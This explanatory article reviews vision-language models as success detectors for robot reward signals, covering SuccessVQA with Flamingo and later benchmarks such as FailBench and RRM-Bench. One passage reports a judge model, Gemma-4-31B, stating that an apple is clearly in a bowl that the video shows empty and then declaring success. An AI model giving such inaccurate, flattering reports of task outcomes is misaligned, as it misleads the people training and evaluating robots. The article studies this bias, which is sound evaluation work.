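# Vision-language models as success detectors for reward signals

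## What a success detector is and how SuccessVQA builds one

A success detector is a model that takes a task description and images or video of an agent at work, and outputs whether the agent accomplished the task. The agent may be a robot arm, a character in a simulated house or a person wearing a camera. Robotics groups want these detectors partly to score finished agents without paying people to watch every recording, and partly to provide the signal that new agents learn from. Google DeepMind (2026) lists success detection among the reasoning abilities critical for robotics. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the company's newer model detects success from raw video instead of still snapshots, to catch failures midway through a task.

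A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose its actions. A reward is a number that grades what the agent did, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the agent receives more reward. When nobody can write the reward as a formula, researchers train another network, called a reward model, to predict it from human judgements. A success detector is a reward model with only two outputs, 1 for a task accomplished and 0 for anything else. These outputs can serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. They can also select the training data for reward-filtered behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns to imitate only the recorded attempts that the detector labelled successful.

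In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du, Konyushkova and colleagues at DeepMind and UC Berkeley proposed treating success detection as visual question answering, a framing they called SuccessVQA. A model receives a short clip and a plain-English question asking whether the task succeeded, and it answers yes or no. The researchers released the paper as a preprint in March and published it later that year at the second Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents (CoLLAs). They tried the method in a simulated household, on a real robot and on first-person human video.

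### Why not simply program the check?

A programmer can sometimes write the test for success directly. A video game keeps a score, and a simulator stores the position of every object, so one line of code can check whether the block is on the shelf. A physical robot has only camera images. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explained that writing a reward by hand then requires either adding sensors to the scene or building a separate perception system, which learning from raw images was supposed to make unnecessary. They instead gave the robot a modest number of examples of successful outcomes, then let it request labels from a person for further states. Robots trained this way learned to place books and drape cloth with one to four hours of real-world interaction.

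Besides the difficulty of perception, Du and colleagues point out that people may disagree about what counts as success. Their extreme example is the instruction to generate an entertaining story. Ordinary chores raise milder versions of the problem, since someone has to decide how straight a row of objects must be to count as a row.

Human labels address both difficulties, but they are expensive, and a reward model trained on them is often accurate only for the tasks and conditions in its training data. If the camera moves, someone has to label a new batch. A more useful detector would learn from "lift a rubber duck" and also handle "lift a toy duck object", and it would keep working when stray objects appear in the scene. Du and colleagues hoped to get this from a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images or video together with text and produces text or scores. Such a model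 has already been trained on a wide variety of images and text before it is used in robotics.

They also had to choose what to ask the human raters. Much work on reward models relies on comparisons, in which a person looks at two attempts and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B at

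P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)),

where r is the reward. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore fix the order of attempts and the distances between them, but they don't fix the point at which failure turns into success, and a rater can rank two attempts that both failed. Many tasks have a definite goal, and Du and colleagues argue that it can then be easier for a person to state directly whether the agent reached it. The price is partial credit: an arm that almost seated a gear gets the same 0 as an arm that never moved.

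### Flamingo

The VLM is Flamingo, which Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) built at DeepMind by joining a pretrained vision network to a pretrained language model.

A vision encoder turns each frame separately into a grid of numerical features, and the model adds a learned marker for the frame's place in time. The Perceiver Resampler, a small network with a fixed set of learned queries, then condenses all these features into 64 vectors, regardless of the number of frames. New cross-attention layers between the language model's layers let each position in the text use those vectors. The language model then predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, given the preceding text and the visual input.

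Untrained layers would feed noise into a language model that already works, so Alayrac and colleagues multiply the output of each new layer by tanh(α), where α is a learnable number that starts at zero. At the start of training, the combined model behaves exactly like the original language model, and visual information enters gradually as α moves away from zero.

Du and colleagues used the smallest version, with about 3.2 billion parameters: 1.4 billion in the language model, 1.2 billion in the cross-attention layers, 435 million in the vision encoder and 194 million in the Resampler. The model's training data came from the web and included about 43 million pages of mixed text and images, about 2.1 billion captioned images and 27 million short videos with descriptions. Training used eight frames from each video, sampled at one frame per second.

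Earlier attempts to use VLMs as reward models mostly relied on CLIP, a model that only scores how well an image matches a sentence. Du and colleagues hypothesised that a model that includes a full language model would handle new wordings better.

### From a recording to questions and answers

The data starts as a set of episodes, each a recording of one full attempt. Human raters watch each episode and mark whether the agent succeeded and, if so, the first frame at which it had. The majority decides whether the episode counts as a success, and the point of success is the median of the frames marked by the raters who saw one. Suppose three raters out of five mark success, at frames 490, 500 and 560. The episode counts as a success from frame 500. How late the last mark falls doesn't affect the median, whereas the mean would have been 517. Every later frame also counts as successful, unless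 the agent undoes its work.

Du and colleagues then split the episode into non-overlapping clips of 211 frames and downsample each clip from 30 frames per second to one. Seven intervals of 30 frames plus one final frame make 211, so each clip yields exactly eight frames about a second apart, which matches the video format Flamingo was trained on.

Each clip gets a question from a fixed template, "Did the robot/agent/person successfully {task}?" If the instruction was to put a cactus to the left of a sofa, those words fill the slot at the end. The answer is yes if the clip ends in one or more success frames, and no otherwise. Take an illustrative episode of 844 frames, which makes four clips, with lasting success from frame 500:

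| Clip | Frames | State at the end of the clip | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–211 | not done | no |
| 2 | 212–422 | not done | no |
| 3 | 423–633 | done since frame 500 | yes |
| 4 | 634–844 | done throughout | yes |

The fourth clip is labeled yes, although it shows a cactus already standing beside a sofa and nobody putting it there. This is harmless for placing a cactus, since the result remains visible. But for a task such as hitting a candle with a pillow, a clip from after the hit would be labeled yes without showing the hit, and the model would have to learn from a label that the clip's eight frames do not support.

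The robot data follow a stricter version of the rule, because an arm can insert a gear and then knock it out again. The answer for a clip is yes only if the clip shows success throughout or contains a single change from failure to success. If the gear goes in, comes out and goes in again within the same seven-second clip, the answer is no, even though the gear is in place at the end.

The first-person videos come from Ego4D, a public collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. They have narration but no task instructions, so Du and colleagues used an unmodified Flamingo to rewrite each narrated sentence as a question. For example, "The person is scooping the ice cream" becomes "Did the person successfully scoop the ice cream?" Ego4D's annotators had also marked the "point of no return", the frame at which an object starts to change state, and Du and colleagues used this frame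 as the point of success. Negative examples come from the frames before it, which often show the action beginning. "Success" is therefore a weaker standard here than in the other two settings. Rolling dough counts as successful once the dough begins to change shape, whether or not the person finishes rolling it.

### Fine-tuning

Du and colleagues then fine-tune Flamingo separately for each setting, meaning that they continue its training on the new question-and-answer pairs. They update the vision encoder, the Resampler and the cross-attention layers and keep the language layers frozen. By the parameter counts above, about 1.8 billion of the 3.2 billion parameters change. They label the result "FT Flamingo 3B", and later sections refer to it as fine-tuned Flamingo. They compare it with bespoke detectors that other engineers had designed and tuned for one setting each.

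Tests done while building Flamingo give indirect support for keeping the language model frozen. When Alayrac and colleagues trained the pretrained language layers along with the rest of the model, its overall score across five benchmarks dropped from 70.7 to 62.7. They attributed the drop to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old knowledge as it fits new data. The test concerned Flamingo's original training, not success detection, but the worry still applies because a detector needs its knowledge of English to interpret instructions it wasn't trained on. Alayrac and colleagues also froze the vision encoder during the original training, but they found that updating it usually helped when they fine-tuned on a particular task, probably in part because they also raised the image resolution.

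For questions with a fixed list of answers, Alayrac and colleagues rank the candidate answers by the probability the model assigns to each. When the candidates are yes and no, this gives a graded score as well as an answer.

### From clips to episodes

The model classifies clips, but a person training or evaluating an agent usually wants to know whether the whole attempt succeeded. Du and colleagues combine the clip classifications in one of two ways, depending on the kind of task.

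On the robot, success is a state of the world in which the gear is on its peg. An episode passes if the model's answer is no for the first clip and yes for the last. The first check matters because the gear may have been in place from the start, in which case the robot deserves no credit. Taken literally, the rule would also fail a robot that seated the gear within the first seven seconds, because the answer for its first clip would be yes.

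In the household, where success may be a behaviour that occurs at any point, an episode passes if any of its clips gets a yes. The 844-frame example passes under both this rule and the robot rule. An episode with the verdicts no, yes, no, no passes in the household but fails on the robot.

The any-clip rule gives the detector more chances to mistake a failed episode for a success. If it wrongly answers yes on 5% of failed clips, independently from clip to clip, the probability of no wrong yes in an episode with four failed clips is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, so the rule labels about 18.5% of such episodes as successes. With three clips, closer to the average of 2.6 in the household training data, the figure is about 14%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because clips from one episode share a room and an instruction, and a detector that misinterprets the instruction on one clip may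 do so on all of them. Such correlation would bring the figure closer to 5%.

The first-and-last rule is more likely to miss a success than to pass a failure. With the same 5% error rate on every clip, it passes only about 4.8% of episodes that fail from beginning to end, whatever their length. But it misses nearly 10% of successes, because it needs correct verdicts on both the first and last clips to recognise one. The any-clip rule would miss the success in the 844-frame example only about 0.2% of the time.

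### How to score a detector

A false positive is a failed attempt that the detector labels a success, and a false negative is a success that it labels a failure. One kind of false positive is a wrong-object failure, in which the agent performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name, such as putting a vase where the cactus should go.

Plain accuracy misleads when one outcome is much more common. If 900 of 1,000 episodes are failures, a detector that always answers no is right 90% of the time and useless. Du and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy. The definition in scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score*, a function in a common software library, is the average of the recall on each class, recall being the share of that class which the detector gets right:

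balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)].

TP and TN are the numbers of successes and failures that the detector classifies correctly, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. A detector that always answers no scores 100% on failures and 0% on successes, for an average of 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a detector errs more on successes or on failures, which can matter a great deal for a reward signal. A lenient detector that catches 95% of successes and 75% of failures scores 85%, as does a strict one that catches 75% of successes and 95% of failures. On the same 1,000 episodes, 100 of them successful, the lenient detector passes 95 successes and 225 failures, so about 30% of the episodes it passes are real successes. The strict one passes 75 successes and 45 failures, which raises that share to 62.5%. A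 policy that imitated the passed episodes would learn mostly from failures with the lenient detector and mostly from successes with the strict one.

Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), uses graded scores and needs no cut-off between yes and no. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. A detector can have a high AUROC and still give wrong answers. If every success scores 0.4 and every failure scores 0.3, the AUROC is 1, but with a cut-off at 0.5 the detector answers no to everything.

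These numbers all depend on where the test recordings come from. An in-distribution test uses unseen recordings that resemble the training data. An out-of-distribution test deliberately changes something, such as the camera angle, the agent or the task. The out-of-distribution figures are arguably more relevant for a detector used as a reward, because a policy keeps changing its behaviour during training and will eventually do things that appear in none of the labelled recordings.

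## Accuracy of the Flamingo detectors in three settings

Du and colleagues checked fine-tuned Flamingo against human labels in all three settings. In the household and robot settings, they also tested bespoke detectors on the same recordings. They didn't expect Flamingo to beat these detectors on recordings that resemble the training data, because other engineers had tuned them for those conditions. They were more interested in how well each detector works when the task or the view changes.

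### The simulated household

The household is a computer-generated 3D house with toys, furniture and other movable objects. One player gives an instruction, such as "bring me the book from the living room", and an agent or a second person tries to carry it out. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes the test procedure behind many of the recordings. The researchers chose moments from games between two people, replayed each game up to that point, and let an agent take over. Human raters watched the result and marked where the agent succeeded or failed. The first version of the test had 160 scenarios, and every agent attempted each one ten times.

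Du and colleagues used only tasks that require the agent to move around and handle objects. Their training set contained 546,887 episodes, or 1,421,111 clips, from September 2021 to April 2022.

The bespoke detector takes 32 frames spread across the episode and extracts features from each with ResNet-101, a standard image-recognition network. A 16-layer transformer combines these features with the instruction and anything the agent said, and outputs a probability of success. The detector was also trained to tell whether an instruction belonged to an episode or came from a different one. An alternative design that judged each frame separately reached only about 70% on known tasks, so the main comparison leaves it out.

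There were three test sets. The table gives balanced accuracy per episode.

| Test set | Clips | Bespoke detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen episodes (a random 10% held back) | 175,952 | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents, known tasks | 462,061 | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents, new tasks | 272,031 | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Human raters are only about 88% accurate because they disagree with one another. Flamingo without fine-tuning scores 50% on all three sets, no better than guessing. Newer models do better without special training. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) found in *FailBench* that the best general-purpose VLM averages 77% on robot recordings.

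On known tasks, both detectors come close to the accuracy of a human rater. The comparison is loose because Abramson and colleagues measured their raters' accuracy, which was close to 90%, on a separate set of reference episodes. The labels also contain errors. When the same team reviewed 100 attempts by human players that raters had marked as failures, they traced 41 of them to the rating rather than the player. Raters had mislabelled 11 successes, judged 15 attempts too strictly and faced 15 ambiguous cases, often over which objects counted as pink or off-white. Du and colleagues took a majority vote, which removes some of this noise, but a detector at 85% may still have little room to improve against such labels.

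The unseen-episodes test is fairly easy to pass because holding back a random tenth of the recordings leaves other attempts at the same scenario in the training data, often by the same agent. The test with new agents is closer to what a detector used as a reward would face, but both detectors scored higher on it than on unseen episodes from familiar agents. New behaviour shouldn't make judging easier, so the two sets probably differ in difficulty for some other reason. The unseen episodes may be harder because they include recordings of human players, which may be messier.

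The new tasks differ from the training tasks in a few important words. The training data includes instructions to arrange objects in an arc or a triangle, and the test includes "arrange 4 pointy objects in a square shape". "Push the train engine with water bird" names objects that no training instruction mentioned. "Hit the candle using the pillow" uses a new verb.

In this setting, the bespoke detector does no better than chance. It performed well with new agents, so the new tasks must account for the drop. Flamingo's 59.3% is clearly better, but it is only about a quarter of the way from chance to the human level. If Flamingo's error rate is the same for successes and failures, it misjudges about four in ten of each.

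Du and colleagues conclude that the detector has "some amount of semantic understanding of the scenes". A more mundane possibility is that Flamingo's language model had already been trained on the words "square" and "hit" in ordinary text. The bespoke detector learned its representation of words from the household data, so it had no useful representation of either word. A bespoke detector with a pretrained text encoder would have shown how much of the gap comes from this difference, but the experiments don't include one.

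The test set also provides less evidence than its size suggests. If each agent attempted the new tasks ten times, as in the original procedure, the 272,031 clips cover far fewer distinct tasks, and a few unusually easy or hard tasks could shift the average.

### Six gear tasks on a real robot

In the robot setting, the visual input varies while the instructions stay the same. A Panda arm performs six tasks, which are inserting or removing a small, medium or large gear on a peg in a basket, in view of a camera on the basket. Human operators controlled the arm for 101,789 demonstrations, and raters labelled each one for all six tasks.

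Du and colleagues fine-tuned a single Flamingo model on all six tasks and compared it with six separate detectors, one per task. Each detector is a ResNet-18, a smaller image network, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs and then trained on randomly altered copies of the robot images. It classifies single frames, and it counts an episode as a success if it classifies the first frame as a failure and the last as a success. Adding more frames did not improve its accuracy.

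The tests used the usual front camera, a back camera that supplied no training images, and the front camera with distractors (two extra pegs and a board) in the basket. Each cell shows balanced accuracy per episode, first for the bespoke detector and then for fine-tuned Flamingo.

| Task | Usual camera | Back camera | Distractor objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert small | 98.0% / 96.0% | 78.0% / 91.0% | 88.8% / 96.1% |
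| Insert medium | 98.4% / 94.4% | 53.1% / 89.8% | 85.0% / 95.6% |
| Insert large | 99.1% / 95.0% | 50.9% / 89.7% | 71.8% / 90.6% |
| Remove small | 97.3% / 82.1% | 85.8% / 76.7% | 93.6% / 82.4% |
| Remove medium | 98.7% / 83.4% | 53.8% / 75.9% | 93.8% / 83.6% |
| Remove large | 98.4% / 87.2% | 72.8% / 79.4% | 92.4% / 84.7% |

With the usual camera, the bespoke detectors score higher on every task. But these scores are weak evidence of accuracy on new recordings, because the test set contains all the training episodes and only 2,076 held-out ones, about 2% of the total. A detector that scored 99% on the training episodes and 50% on the held-out ones would still score about 98% overall.

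*RoboCat* (2023), another DeepMind paper, used similar detectors on robot tasks that included inserting and removing gears. These were also ResNet-18 networks trained one per task, though with three cameras, and their accuracy was around 90%. The team considered this too low for reporting results and counted successes by eye instead. The 90% figure covers other tasks too and may not be balanced accuracy, but it suggests that 97–99% overstates how accurate such detectors are in use.

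#### Why removal scores are low

Flamingo's accuracy of 82–87% on removal is surprisingly low, because nearly all of those test episodes were in its training data. Poor generalisation therefore can't explain the errors. Du and colleagues suspect that an imbalance in the data caused them. They had five times as much data for insertion as for removal, and the two tasks are the same motion in reverse, so a single model may have become more accurate on one and less accurate on the other. The bespoke detectors avoided any such trade-off because each learned only one task.

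A side experiment fits this explanation. The researchers retrained both kinds of detector on only 100 to 200 episodes per task, which made the amounts of insertion and removal data roughly equal, and evaluated them on the same test set.

| Task | Bespoke detector, small training set | Fine-tuned Flamingo, small training set |
|---|---|---|
| Insert small | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Insert medium | 70.2% | 85.3% |
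| Insert large | 89.7% | 93.2% |
| Remove small | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| Remove medium | 95.3% | 86.7% |
| Remove large | 95.7% | 87.1% |

When trained on the full data, Flamingo averaged about 11 points higher on insertion than on removal. With the small, roughly equal training sets, the gap shrank to 4 points. On removing the medium gear, Flamingo did better with a couple of hundred episodes than with the full data. Retraining on a large balanced set would have been a more direct check.

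The scoring rule may also contribute. It counts Flamingo as wrong on any episode in which the operator finishes within the first seven-second clip, whereas a bespoke detector only has to classify the first frame as a failure. Pulling a gear off is presumably quicker than fitting one, so this would lower accuracy more on removal. Accuracy per clip would settle this, but the robot results are only per episode.

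The small-data experiment was meant to show that Flamingo needs fewer labels. Du and colleagues correctly report that it lost less accuracy than the bespoke detector on five of the six tasks. But each type of detector is more accurate on three tasks, and their averages are nearly the same, at 84.4% for the bespoke detectors and 83.4% for Flamingo. This experiment is arguably the fairest comparison on the usual camera, since a detector trained on 200 episodes has not seen the vast majority of each task's 50,000 to 60,000 test episodes. The choice of those 200 episodes could affect the results a good deal, but the researchers give only one result per task, without repeating the draw.

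#### The back camera and the distractors

The paper's clearest result comes from the back camera. Flamingo loses between 4.6 and 7.8 points of accuracy, while the bespoke detectors lose between 11.5 and 48.3 and fall close to chance on three tasks. Flamingo is more accurate on all six tasks except removing the small gear.

Results are more mixed with distractors in the basket. Flamingo's accuracy barely changes on three tasks, rises by 1.2 points on inserting the medium gear, and falls by 2.5 points on removing the large gear and 4.5 on inserting it. The bespoke detectors' accuracy falls on every task, by up to 27.4 points, but they are still 8 to 11 points more accurate than Flamingo on all three removal tasks because they started far ahead on them. Averaged over the six tasks, Flamingo scores 88.8% and the bespoke detectors 87.6%.

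The extra pegs may not account for all of the bespoke detectors' drop in accuracy. The starting figure comes from mostly familiar episodes, while the scenes with distractors must be new recordings, so part of the drop could be the ordinary difference between old and new episodes. The average after the drop, 87.6%, is not far below the figure in *RoboCat*. However, this difference can't explain the results from the back camera, where some detectors fell to 51–54%. Flamingo's scores stayed level on the new recordings, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the old ones.

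The tests cover one alternative camera position and one set of distractors, and they all use the same arm, basket and gears. Du and colleagues also want detectors to withstand changes in lighting and background, but they did not test these.

The tests are also limited by the kind of failures they contain. Each of the six tasks is tested on at least 50,000 episodes, which makes at least 300,000 in total, but there are only about 104,000 recordings, so recordings must be reused across tests. Many "failures" to insert the small gear are therefore probably recordings of an operator handling a different gear or removing the small one. These are easier to recognise than a gear resting crookedly on its peg, which is the kind of failure a half-trained policy is likely to produce.

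### Is pretraining the reason?

Du and colleagues hypothesise that Flamingo is more robust to changed conditions because it was pretrained on very varied images and text. This is plausible, but their experiments can't separate pretraining from the other differences between the detectors. In the robot setting, Flamingo is a far larger network, processes eight frames from each clip while the bespoke detector processes one frame at a time, and was trained on six tasks together. In the household setting, it has a different architecture and receives the episode in pieces. Any of these differences might affect robustness. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in architecture as well as pretraining, and they present the bespoke detectors as the best available designs for familiar conditions. The comparison is therefore more useful for choosing a detector than for explaining why one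 works.

Research on image classifiers includes cleaner experiments. CLIP, the image–text matching model, is unusually robust to changes in its images, and one popular explanation was that it learned from language. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested this by training models on the same images with either captions or ordinary class labels. It found that the extra robustness came from the variety of the training images, not from the captions. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) extended such comparisons and reported that architecture, model size and image resolution can all have substantial effects. Flamingo and a ResNet-18 differ in all three, among other differences.

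The equivalent for success detection would be to train Flamingo's architecture on the gear data with and without its web pretraining, giving both versions the same frames. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces a robot reward model, reports a similar but less controlled comparison. Replacing the model's pretrained VLM with an enlarged version of an earlier reward model's architecture made every measure much worse. The researchers conclude that large-scale pretraining is essential. The result supports the hypothesis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining because the architecture changed too.

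### First-person video

The first-person videos from Ego4D are far more varied than those from the household and gear-basket settings. For *Ego4D*, Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) collected 3,670 hours of video from 931 people in nine countries, and the written narrations contain 1,772 different verbs and 4,336 nouns. This setting has no bespoke detector, so the only comparison is with Flamingo before fine-tuning. Accuracy is measured per clip because one video contains many actions.

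The success label here is the point of no return, the frame at which an object starts to change. Grauman and colleagues had annotators mark this frame, one before the change, and one after it for research on how people change objects with their hands. The "after" frame, which shows a completed change, would have been closer to the everyday meaning of success. The negative examples come from the part of the same eight-second clip that precedes the "before" frame.

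Fine-tuned Flamingo reached 99% balanced accuracy on its training clips and 62% on clips from held-out videos. Without fine-tuning it scored 50%, and 52% with four worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning helped, but the 37-point gap means that most of what the model learned was specific to the training clips. Du and colleagues say that generalising to new videos and tasks in this setting is currently difficult.

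The 62% is also hard to interpret as accuracy at detecting success. A positive and a negative clip can come from the same action and carry the same question, such as whether the person successfully rolled the dough. The model then can't infer the answer from the wording, but it only has to decide whether the dough has started to change. This is close to the Ego4D benchmark task of detecting whether any object in a clip changes state. The dataset construction does not pair clips with questions about the wrong action or object.

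More importantly, the negatives are earlier moments of actions that people went on to complete. If someone opens a jar, the negative clip shows a hand reaching for the lid. A failed attempt, in which someone twists the lid and puts the jar down unopened, would appear among the negatives only by accident. A detector could therefore do well on this test by distinguishing earlier moments from later ones, and still reward a robot that twists the lid without opening the jar.

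## Later tests across robots, laboratories and tasks

Fine-tuned Flamingo performed well when Du and colleagues moved the camera on one robot, but it scored only 59.3% on new household tasks. It is hard to predict from those results how a detector would perform on another robot in another laboratory. Several groups have since tested this, and by 2026 they were also testing general-purpose VLMs that had not been specially trained for success detection.

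### An early test with a small open model

In *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, Luo (2024) fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, to answer yes-or-no questions about single images of a robot. After training on 25 recordings of a UR5 arm sweeping a cloth across a table, the detector reached 95% balanced accuracy on new images of that task. Without fine-tuning, MiniGPT-4 scored 49%, partly because it had trouble giving a plain yes or no.

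Luo then reworded the instruction in eight ways, which lowered the score by only 1 point. Rotating, cropping, blurring and otherwise altering the images lowered it by 20 points, and all the errors on altered images were missed successes. Luo concluded that the vision side was probably the bottleneck.

The result on wording is weaker than it looks. The detector probably learned from cloth sweeping alone, so it could ignore the instruction altogether, in which case rewording would have no effect. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models are sensitive to paraphrasing.

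Transfer between environments was poor. A detector trained on 400 recordings from Bridge, a large collection from kitchens, tabletops and other settings, scored 52% on the UR5 cloth task because it missed 94% of the successes. Adding the Bridge recordings to the 25 from the UR5 lowered accuracy from 95% to 90%. Within Bridge, the detector reached 70.3% on tasks it hadn't seen, though Luo tested this on only 25 recordings. As in Du and colleagues' Ego4D test, the "failures" were earlier moments in successful attempts.

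### Making failures out of successes

Luo had to use earlier moments because large robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure from such demonstrations in two ways.

There are two ways to turn a recording of a robot succeeding into an example of partial or complete failure. The first is to keep the video and change the instruction. A VLM describes the recording, and a language model then proposes other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, if the robot put a pepper in a pot on the stove, the recording is a complete failure for the instruction "clean the pot on the stove". The second is to keep the instruction and end the video before the robot finishes. Another VLM check discards examples whose label doesn't fit.

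The labels are grades from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met) rather than yes or no. Lee and colleagues combined these examples with recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people at several institutions run policies on the same type of robot and score how far each attempt got. These recordings include failures that happened naturally. The researchers fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, on about 45,000 examples.

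The table shows the mean absolute error of the 4-billion-parameter model when trained on different data. This error is the average distance between the predicted grade and the correct one, so lower is better.

| Training data | All sources | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL as released) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Demonstrations and RoboArena, no made-up failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
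| The same, plus shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Across all sources, adding made-up failures to the training data cut the error from 1.450 to 0.845. But 1.450 is higher than the untrained model's error, which suggests that training without them made the model worse. Every demonstration in that training data had a grade of 5, so the model could learn to give a 5 to anything that looked like a demonstration. On RoboArena, where the failures are natural, the made-up ones made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues argue that they are needed for breadth, since RoboArena covers a single robot platform. That may be right, but the benchmark has no natural failures from other robots to test it with.

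The benchmark contains 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot, and a person verified every label. Lee and colleagues ranked 22 models on it. Their 8-billion-parameter model, RoboReward-8B, came first with an error of 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, came eleventh at 0.906.

The errors behind these averages differ widely between sources. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one collection of household tasks and 1.366 on tabletop tasks with a PR2 robot. RoboReward-8B ranked well overall but had an error of 1.394 on a two-armed robot, so a model's overall rank is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular robot.

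### Fourteen sources at once

FailBench, which Navasardyan and colleagues released in September 2026, relies much less on made-up failures. Its 2,197 attempts come from 14 public sources and keep those sources' labels, and three quarters of the failures occurred naturally. Of the 13 detectors the team tested, Gemini 3 Flash did best. It averaged 77% balanced accuracy, with scores on individual sources ranging from 60% to 90%.

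The hardest source shows a robot assembling and disassembling parts on a task board. In the main comparison, detectors averaged 52% on it, barely above guessing, and none exceeded 60%. One model reached 65% in follow-up runs with other settings. The visible difference between a fully seated peg and a partly seated one may be a few dozen pixels, and some of the evidence is contact force, which cameras don't record.

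Navasardyan and colleagues also checked some of the errors by hand. Detectors mostly caught wrong-object failures, but they often missed a slipped grasp or an object released in the wrong place. The type of robot didn't seem to matter. The researchers followed no fixed procedure and checked a small share of the errors, so they present this as an impression rather than a measurement.

They also noticed a bias towards "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. Most of the examples come from the written reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B. In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma's output describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl and gives a verdict of success. Longer reasoning didn't fix such errors. Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters before a wrong answer and 1,464 before a right one.

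Some detectors have the opposite bias. Two of the specialised detectors in FailBench label almost everything a failure. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 labelled most successful attempts as grasping failures. Anyone using a detector as a reward therefore has to check whether it errs towards success or failure.

Navasardyan and colleagues raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7% by cropping the video to the region that would show whether the task had succeeded. To find that region, they gave Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction and had it draw a box. They then asked for a verdict on the cropped video as before. Cropping corrected 223 errors but introduced 160 new ones. Accuracy rose by nearly 11 points on one simulated source, where the workspace is wide and the decisive object small, but fell by 4 to 5 points on two others. On assembly it rose by only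 about 2 points.

### Newer models and missing camera views

Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better on FailBench. The available scores for newer models come from other tests, which are hard to compare with FailBench. *MotorMind* (2026) tested a range of VLMs on 240 questions about robot scenes, a third of which were about whether a subgoal was complete. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate on every type of question and averaged 72.9%.

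*RUIBench* (2026) reports much higher figures. GPT-6 Astra used the last camera images to judge robot tasks carried out by two AI agents, and it confirmed 95.4% of one agent's true completions and 98.7% of the other's. But the researchers had left out six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, because the judge rejected many true completions on them. The percentages also cover only true completions, so they give no false-positive rate.

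*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced RRM-Bench-1K, the broadest test of recent models, which uses 1,117 videos of five robots performing 52 tasks. The paper reports results for 27 reward models and general-purpose VLMs, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The best were good at ranking whole attempts. When several attempts at the same task differed in how much they completed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most complete one its highest final score at least three quarters of the time. Picking at random would have found the most complete attempt less than half the time.

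The models did worse at following an attempt from moment to moment. When shown a whole video in order, GPT-6.1 Sol detected only 24% of the moments when progress was lost. General-purpose VLMs were much more sensitive to a dropped object than to one put in the wrong place. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction.

Up to three cameras filmed each attempt, and annotators marked more than a third of the individual views as showing too little to judge the task. Liang and colleagues compared good and poor views of the same moments, and nearly every model was less accurate with the poor view. None of the 27 models had a way to report that the decisive part was out of sight. When the researchers asked the models to compare two moments in a view that showed nothing relevant, most still reported progress.

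SuccessVQA has the same gap, since its only answers are yes and no. Unclear outcomes are common outside benchmarks too. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person labelled 200 robot videos that hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and for 65 of them couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded. A detector that must answer yes or no will still label each of those videos, and a training program will treat those labels like any others.

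### Fine-tuned detectors against their base models

FailBench includes five detectors that other teams fine-tuned to judge robot attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues compared each with the general-purpose model it was built from, using the same prompts and inputs.

| Specialised detector | Balanced accuracy | Its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| RoboReward-8B | 61.9% | 67.5% |
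| ViFailback-8B | 58.7% | 67.5% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 51.4% | 55.5% |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 50.3% | 50.6% |

All five score below their base models, though Guardian and FailSense are practically tied with theirs. Guardian scores far higher than its base model on the two sources its own developers created, but 4 points lower on the other eleven.

A simpler explanation for RoboFAC's low score is that it tends to label recordings as failures whether or not the robot succeeded. The RoboFAC paper reported 80.6% accuracy, but 79.7% of the recordings in its test set were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have done nearly as well. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same dataset, RoboFAC labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

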